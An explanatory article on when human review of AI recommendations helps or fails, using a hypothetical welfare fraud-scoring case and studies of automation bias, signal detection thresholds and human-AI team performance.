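# When human oversight of AI recommendations works, and when it fails through deference

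## What is the human in the loop supposed to do?

In many public agencies, courts, hospitals and companies, an AI system recommends a decision and a person, called the *human in the loop*, must accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. Legislators and managers treat this as a safeguard because they assume the person will notice when the system is wrong. Whether the person does depends partly on what they are there to do, which organisations often leave unstated.

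In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a welfare office opens a claim for housing support. A system trained on earlier investigations has given the claimant a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and recommends stopping payment. The file also holds payslips, a bank statement and a letter from the claimant, and forty more claims are waiting. The caseworker can accept the recommendation or *override* it by making a different decision. If they let the score replace their own assessment, that is *deference*, which can be reasonable when someone has good grounds to think the system is right more often than they are.

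### Approving, monitoring and setting aims

The office could also put people in other positions. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI distinguish three roles. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, which the guidelines call "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases (quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*). A human on the loop helps design the system and then monitors it in use. A human in command decides what the system is for and when to use it, and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, may decide not to use it at all.

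Approving and monitoring are easy to confuse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. If payments continue until the caseworker signs the stop order, the caseworker is a "gate", and the process cannot produce a decision without them. If payments stop automatically after a day unless someone objects, the caseworker is a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A compulsory signature makes the caseworker a gate, even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance as a form of control from outside the process, provided that people can revisit the limits once they have seen the system run. For example, a head of office might rule that no score alone may stop payments to families with children.

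Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if the organisation has prepared them, and put them in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A caseworker who clicks "approve" forty times without reading is a necessary part of the process but doesn't oversee it. The difficulty is that the welfare office expects the same person to keep the claims moving and to step back and ask whether the system is working. Baum and Laux think this is sometimes unavoidable, and suggest that an independent reviewer higher up should then monitor the overall pattern of decisions.

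It also matters what the person can do with a recommendation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the range with a route planner, which might give the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step. If the welfare software drafts a stop letter that the caseworker can only send or hold, the caseworker can prevent a wrongful stop but cannot choose a better option, such as a smaller deduction or a request for documents.

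### Three jobs at one desk

Most people expect the human in the loop to catch errors. Suppose the score is high because an employer reported the same month's wages twice. The payslips show this, and the right decision is to keep paying. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a real case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud. The system sent them questionnaires, but many did not check the mailboxes where these arrived. When no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The difference suggests that review helped, although the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest.

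Suppose every figure in the file is correct. The claimant's partner sleeps at the flat three nights a week, and the rule reduces support for couples who "live together". Payslips can't show whether three nights a week counts as living together. This is a *judgement call*, a decision on which reasonable people could defend more than one answer. The caseworker acts here as an *interpreter*, a person who decides what an AI output means for a case and how a rule applies to it. The caseworker also has to interpret the score. An 87 may be an estimated probability or only a ranking against other claims, but either way it is not a finding that this claimant lied. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives similar examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends that a benefits system alert a person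 when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there is undocumented hardship.

Changing the rule takes longer. Over a year, the caseworker notices that seasonal farm workers keep getting high scores because their income is irregular. Each override helps one claimant, but the next month the system flags another. Preventing this requires changing the threshold, the training data or the regulation itself, and a caseworker usually has no power over any of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates "real-time" oversight, which corrects single outputs, from "systemic" oversight, which looks at results in aggregate and can lead to retraining or redesign. It adds a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The link between the caseworker's overrides and systemic oversight is mostly record-keeping. The EDPS's *Checklist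 on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for organisations to record and analyse all overrides. If nobody acts on such records, the result can be *lock-in*, where a rule no longer changes because the system that applies it keeps reproducing it.

A person can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others. A caseworker who is good at spotting double-counted wages may have little idea what the legislature meant by "live together". Another may interpret the rule thoughtfully but apply it to the wrong figures. Caseworkers who diligently override the system can even make the rule less likely to change. If they correct the seasonal workers' cases without reporting it, complaints fall and the system seems to managers to be working. The EDPS treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign that a system is not fit for use, but managers can see that sign only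 if someone counts the interventions.

The three jobs also require different evidence. A researcher can test error-catching by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. Judgement calls have no answer key, and a change to the rules takes months or years to appear, if it appears at all. A reviewer's good score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well that reviewer makes judgement calls, and almost no evidence of whether the rules will improve.

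### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated advice over available contrary evidence. It is narrower than deference, which can occur without such evidence. The EDPS notes that people often follow a system's recommendation even when it conflicts with their training. Experimenters have measured automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms, among others.

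Deference leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* means acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the caseworker stops a payment even though payslips in the file disprove the score. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a forged tenancy agreement may go unnoticed on a claim with a low score. If an office sends only flagged claims to a caseworker, the caseworker cannot correct omission errors, because they never see the unflagged claims.

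The human should accept recommendations that are right and override those that are wrong, which is called *appropriate reliance*. A count of overrides doesn't measure this. Suppose the system flags 100 claims, 70 of them correctly. A caseworker who accepts every flag gets 70 decisions right. One who overrides 30 at random looks more independent but gets only 58 right on average, by accepting 49 of the correct flags and rejecting 9 of the wrong ones. To beat 70, a caseworker has to override more wrong flags than correct ones, which takes some information or skill that helps tell them apart.

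### Other reasons to keep a person there

Accuracy is only one reason for having a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they want. They deliberately count people with no real influence over the outcome as in the loop, because the law so often puts such people there. Applied to the welfare office, the list looks like this:

| Role | What the caseworker is there to do |
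|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit the result to the claimant's circumstances, counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show the claimant the respect of a decision by a person |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the agency has done something about the risks |
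| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep the job in human hands |
| Interface | Enter the claimant's information and explain the result |

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its output, but could do without the power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb liability only needs to be present. The roles can also conflict. An agency might keep a caseworker for the sake of dignity even if decisions become less accurate. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors.

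Legitimacy is a delicate reason to put a human in the loop. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. A human signature may therefore make a decision more acceptable to the claimant even if the signatory checked nothing. If the caseworker writes a reason afterwards without knowing how the score was produced, that reason is only a rationalisation.

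The nine roles do not include changing the rule over time, probably because the definition limits the loop to a single decision. Crootof and colleagues themselves call this framing misleading and argue that regulators should govern the whole system, including the people who design it, buy it and set its targets.

A person who is in the loop to be accountable can end up taking the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they protect the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, then faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

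Elish's fuller example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but objects that the headline left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

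The caseworker is in a similar position, because they sign the letter but cannot inspect the score. If the agency wrongly cuts off a family, it can blame the caseworker who signed. Giving the caseworker more say does not fully solve this. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person and a system pass the work back and forth, it becomes easier to explain what went into the decision but harder to say who is responsible for it. The EDPS wants organisations to look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

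The classic account of the wider worry about human monitors also comes from control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, observed that designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator with whatever they could not automate. Much of what is left is watching, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Long use of automation also erodes operators' ability to do the task unaided (*deskilling*), so they are out of practice when they have to take over, which is likely to be when the task is unusually hard. Bainbridge's more serious irony is that the computer is there because it does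 the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the job properly, and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". The half-hour limit applies loosely at best to a caseworker, who works through a queue of files rather than watching a display, but the last point applies almost unchanged. If the office bought the scoring system because it finds patterns across thousands of claims that no caseworker could see, the caseworker cannot redo the calculation and has to judge the score by whatever else is in the file.

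## What must be true for a human check to improve on the AI alone?

A caseworker who has the final say on a fraud score may not be a useful check on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight and lists four things a person needs to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

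*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The caseworker lacks it if the "hold" button records an objection but the payment system cancels the transfer anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. An option that works but is unattractive still counts. A caseworker who could save one claimant only by halting the whole day's payments has causal power, even if they will rarely use it.

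*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognize the risk and know which action would reduce it. If the screen shows the 87 but not the payslips, the caseworker has no grounds for holding the letter, even though they can. They don't need complete knowledge, but they may need some that isn't technical, such as how farms pay seasonal workers.

*Self-control* means being able to decide on a course of action and follow through. A caseworker at the end of a double shift who reads each file without taking it in has lost that ability. Sterz and colleagues say a job can also undermine self-control by being so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, so self-control depends partly on how the office designs the work.

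Finally, the person has to want to reduce the risk (*fitting intentions*). If the office rewards caseworkers for money saved, one who notices the double-counted wages and could easily hold the letter might still send it.

Many features of a workplace affect several of these conditions at once. Time pressure can leave a caseworker too little time to understand a file or, in extreme cases, even to press the button. Having to answer for decisions may make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that a caseworker who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, even when they can see the system is wrong. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so a caseworker whose "hold" button does nothing is not responsible for the stopped payment, even if they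 signed the letter.

A person can meet all four conditions reasonably well and still make the office's decisions worse by overriding too many correct recommendations. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

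### How many good answers can a reviewer afford to spoil?

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as stopping or continuing a payment, one of which is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the caseworker overrides, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the caseworker wrongly overrides. With only two answers, overriding an error always gives the right result. The final decision is therefore right when the AI was right and the caseworker left it alone, or when the AI was wrong and the caseworker stepped in:

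joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

This is higher than *a* only if the errors fixed, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber the right answers spoiled, *af*, which means *r*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). Someone who overrides at random has *r* equal to *f*, a ratio of 1, so they can improve only on an AI that is wrong more than half the time.

Improving on the AI gets much harder as the AI becomes more accurate. The share of its errors that a reviewer catches, divided by the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, must exceed 9 when the AI is 90 percent accurate, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. For example, suppose two caseworkers separately review a system that is right 95 percent of the time, and each catches half of its errors. If one wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct answers and the other 2 percent, the first lowers accuracy to 94.65 percent and the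 second raises it to 95.6 percent.

A reviewer who improves on one AI system can also make a better one less accurate, even if the reviewer's habits stay the same. The caseworker with the 3 percent rate would raise a 90 percent accurate system to 92.3 percent, and would improve on any system up to about 94.3 percent. If the office then bought a system more accurate than that, the same caseworker would introduce more errors than they corrected. In practice *r* and *f* would probably change too, since the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot.

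A human check can make decisions much less accurate than the AI alone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people saw predictions from a model that was right about 90 percent of the time. Their final accuracy was 76 percent. By the formula, even if they fixed none of the model's errors, they must have overturned roughly 15 percent of its correct verdicts, and more if they fixed some.

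A human check can more easily improve on the AI if people see only the cases on which the AI is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. When human raters took over the cases where its confidence was 0.62 or less, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. The AI was right on only 60.5 percent of those cases, so a ratio of about 1.5 was enough. The humans were right on 71.3 percent of them. The drawback is that nobody checks the answers the AI gets confidently wrong.

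The formula understates the hurdle when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can spot an error and replace it with another wrong answer. It doesn't apply to judgement calls, which have no answer key from which to calculate *a*.

### Suspicion and the threshold for acting on it

Two caseworkers can have different override rates because one is better at telling good recommendations from bad, or because one is more willing to object. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight, with "the AI is wrong" as the signal.

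Suppose every recommendation leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The caseworker overrides whenever suspicion passes a certain level. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold*, c, is how far the level for overriding lies above the midpoint between those averages. If suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, both can be worked out from the override rates:

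d′ = z(*r*) − z(*f*)

c = −½[z(*r*) + z(*f*)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The better of the two caseworkers above (*r* = 0.50, *f* = 0.02) has a d′ of about 2.05 and a c of about 1.03.

Now suppose this caseworker becomes more deferential. They are just as good at telling right from wrong recommendations, but they want stronger grounds before they object, so c rises to 1.5. They now catch only about 32 percent of the AI's errors instead of 50 percent. Yet joint accuracy rises to about 96 percent, because they also overturn far fewer correct recommendations, and the AI makes nineteen of those for every error.

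The table shows results for the same caseworker over 10,000 claims, 500 of which the AI gets wrong. In the last column, missing an AI error is assumed to do ten times as much harm as overriding a correct answer.

| Threshold | AI errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Joint accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 5,000 |
| c = 1.5 | 159 | 55 | 96.0% | 3,465 |
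| c = 1.03 | 250 | 190 | 95.6% | 2,690 |
| c = 0.31 | 382 | 861 | 90.2% | 2,041 |

A manager who looks only at accuracy would favour the most deferential caseworker and conclude that the most suspicious one is worse than having no human check. But given the harm assumed for each kind of mistake, the most suspicious caseworker does the least harm. Deference can therefore raise average accuracy while weakening the safeguard, and an organisation can't choose between caseworkers until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. In the welfare office, wrongly stopping a family's rent support may be far worse than paying a dishonest claimant for another month.

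*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the AI were wrong than if it were right. The person should override when that ratio exceeds the odds that the AI is right, multiplied by the loss from a wrong override and divided by the loss from a missed error. Each loss includes the benefit the correct decision would have brought. If the AI is 95 percent accurate and the losses are equal, the ratio must exceed 19. If the loss from a missed error is ten times as large, the ratio need only exceed 1.9, which for this caseworker corresponds to the c of 0.31 in the table.

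People also shift their thresholds without deciding to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people looked for a target in images. The rarer the target was, the more often they missed it and the less often they raised false alarms. If the same happens with AI errors, which seems likely, reviewers of a very accurate system will drift towards accepting everything. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes but didn't remove the shift. In one condition where the target appeared in 10 percent of images, individuals missed it more than half the time, and combining their answers increased the miss rate.

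An office that tests its reviewers by planting errors and counting only how many they catch rewards people who object to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends also including statements that are surprising but true, and scoring reviewers on whether they leave those alone. It warns that such tests usually contain few errors, so a perfect score is common and would make d′ infinite. The standard fix is to add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

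Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. For unfair outputs, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which objections are hits and which are false alarms.

### A shift that accuracy does not reveal

A recommendation can change how much evidence people require even when their accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 people in Britain, using word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants judged whether the words contained a particular theme. A control group worked unaided. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One of these got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations.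 A fifth group got help examining the evidence but no recommendation.

The threshold in this experiment, c, is the evidence people needed before saying a theme was present, not the evidence they needed to override the AI. Unaided participants were cautious, with an estimated c of 1.16. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21. The other group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. The five groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d′.

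Similarly, a system's verdicts could lead a caseworker to need less evidence before concluding that a claimant is lying, and the office's accuracy figures might never show it. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no steadier than other people's. The experiment used short puzzles and members of the public, so it does not show what fraud investigators would do. Even the groups given recommendations remained cautious on average. Still, the results show that an evaluation based only on accuracy can miss a change in who gets wrongly accused.

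### What happened when researchers compared people, AI and both together

Many experiments have measured whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone. The first large synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the caseworker does.

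The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used one experimental design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
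| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from how well people chose when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, while people who do barely better than chance on hotel reviews have little basis for doubting the AI. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the figures.

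These experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. The same three researchers have since built a successor that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier synthesis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison, and removing outliers reduced the gap to −0.20. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

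Neither synthesis rules out a useful human check. Both measured average performance, on whatever scale each experiment used, and generally gave no extra weight to rare but serious errors. But they do undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it better by default.

### When both make the same mistakes

A reviewer can only correct an error they don't share. If the same duplicated wage report misleads both the scoring system and the caseworker, the caseworker will check the file and agree with the 87. *r* is zero for that kind of error, however much power and goodwill the caseworker has.

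*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap. The study collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, and took the most common answer among three raters. That answer was right 62.5 percent of the time, while the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

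Always accepting the human answer would give an *r* of about 37 percent and an *f* of about 24 percent. Their ratio is 1.5, below the 1.9 required at Sonnet's accuracy. Harmful changes outnumbered useful corrections, and none of the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried could reliably tell the two apart.

The overlap was greater when people saw the AI's work. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, they were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions it got wrong, down from 36.7 percent unaided. When the model Gemini instead broke each question into parts and filled in most of them, there was a similar fall, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters did better on questions the models got right. The share of AI agents' unsafe plans that raters judged correctly fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with the candidate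 answers and 84.9 percent with the filled-in parts, while raters got better at recognising safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. Still, fewer corrections with little change in overall accuracy is what one would expect from deference.

There may also be few AI errors that people can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people, who were 49.9 percent accurate, with a model that was 68.9 percent accurate. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident the person and the model were raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

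A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer can judge independently, but may still reach the same answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses ten datasets of human decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about deepfake videos. It examines cases where one person disagreed with the AI and a second person judged without seeing the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that some cases mislead both people and AI.

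A second AI may help even less. In Shi and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Prompting a model to think differently doesn't reliably help either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that asked for contrarian reasoning or told a model to correct for likely human errors. In all but one case, the model's forecasting errors still went in the same direction as people's.

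Shared evidence causes a further problem when people don't realise that the AI has used it too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose one claim in ten is fraudulent, and a missing bank statement multiplies the odds of fraud by four. When the statement is missing, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. The AI gives the claim a high score only because the same statement is missing. A caseworker who counts the score as a second piece of evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64 percent.

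In Amin and colleagues' model, AI advice helps if the new information in it outweighs the damage from such double counting. When the AI and the person draw on largely separate evidence, even an imperfect decision-maker benefits from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a much stronger one makes them better. When nearly everything overlaps, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better. This result is theoretical, but it suggests asking what information the caseworker has that the system lacks. If the score already reflects the payslips and the bank statement, rereading them adds little, and the caseworker may be most likely to catch an error by reading the claimant's letter.

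## How often do people accept a wrong recommendation?

A caseworker who has evidence the system lacks can still ignore that evidence and accept the system's score. To measure how often people accept wrong recommendations, researchers need cases where the right answer is known. They usually mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count how many people follow the wrong ones. Published figures range from about 7 percent to well over half, but much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies counted and what they compared people with.

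### A simulated cockpit

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

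Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 3 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Both groups also had to use the joystick, so divided attention alone doesn't explain the difference.

Commission errors were even more common. Students followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. These errors have no comparison group, because only students who received the instructions could follow them.

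The students deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 percent on average when it was really 94 percent. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the group without the aid, because it helped with the many ordinary events and hurt their performance only on the few where it failed.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots made a similar mistake. The alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

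### Agreement and deference

The cleanest way to measure a system's influence is to record a person's first judgement, show them the system's advice, and count how often a correct first judgement becomes a wrong one. Researchers need the first judgement because agreement alone doesn't prove deference. A caseworker may agree with 95 of 100 fraud scores because both the caseworker and the system are right, and a caseworker who agrees with a wrong score might have made the same mistake alone.

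In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Most of it showed that decision support improved performance overall, but they warned that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. They proposed measuring automation bias by counting how often people changed a right decision to a wrong one after receiving advice. In the medical studies they reviewed, the rate was between 6 and 11 percent.

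*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they went through the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a working model, with no planted errors. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

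In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7 percent, people changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. In 29, they changed a wrong estimate to a correct one after receiving correct advice. Although the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones, estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI assistance. This can happen because the count includes small moves across the 25 percent line but leaves out large improvements that don't cross it.

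The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, not of the AI's errors. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right and others where the expert was wrong to begin with, and in neither case could wrong advice lead an expert to abandon a correct answer. If, for illustration, the AI was wrong in 140 assessments and the experts had first got 100 of those right, the same 38 changes would mean that they abandoned 38 percent of those correct answers.

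On the other hand, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who puts an image at 27 percent one day might put it at 23 percent two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't show how often that happens.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice, which is useful when the answer is a number. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

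weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a caseworker first thinks there is a 30 percent chance of fraud, the system says 80 percent and the caseworker settles on 55 percent, they have moved 25 of the 50 points towards the system's estimate, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The pathology experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure limited to that range. Splitting the difference is often sensible when the advice is independent of one's own estimate, so this average isn't alarming in itself. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, although not as far.

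Changes from right to wrong were equally frequent with and without a ten-second countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, off by about 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

Even the cleanest measure of deference, how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong recommendation, may understate deference in ordinary work. A caseworker usually sees the score before forming any view of the claim, and having to form a judgement first may make people more willing to stick to it. An office also can't measure deference by logging which documents the caseworker opens. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong automated advice after viewing enough information to know it was wrong.

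### Doctors who received bad advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

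The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, shows how often each group would have been right over those 40 images if the rates had held throughout.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

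The suggestions alone were right 70 percent of the time. By this estimate, only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. Each of the three groups also rejected nearly a fifth or more of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying them.

The inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. That gap combines any benefit from correct advice with any harm from wrong advice. If they would have been right half the time unaided, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 30. A wrong rating also may not be the one the AI suggested, since the scale has several categories.

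In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. This resembles the students' failure to notice unannounced events. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

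Chatbots give doctors a written diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors inserted into three of the six.

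Physicians offered only the original advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the group offered the flawed set.

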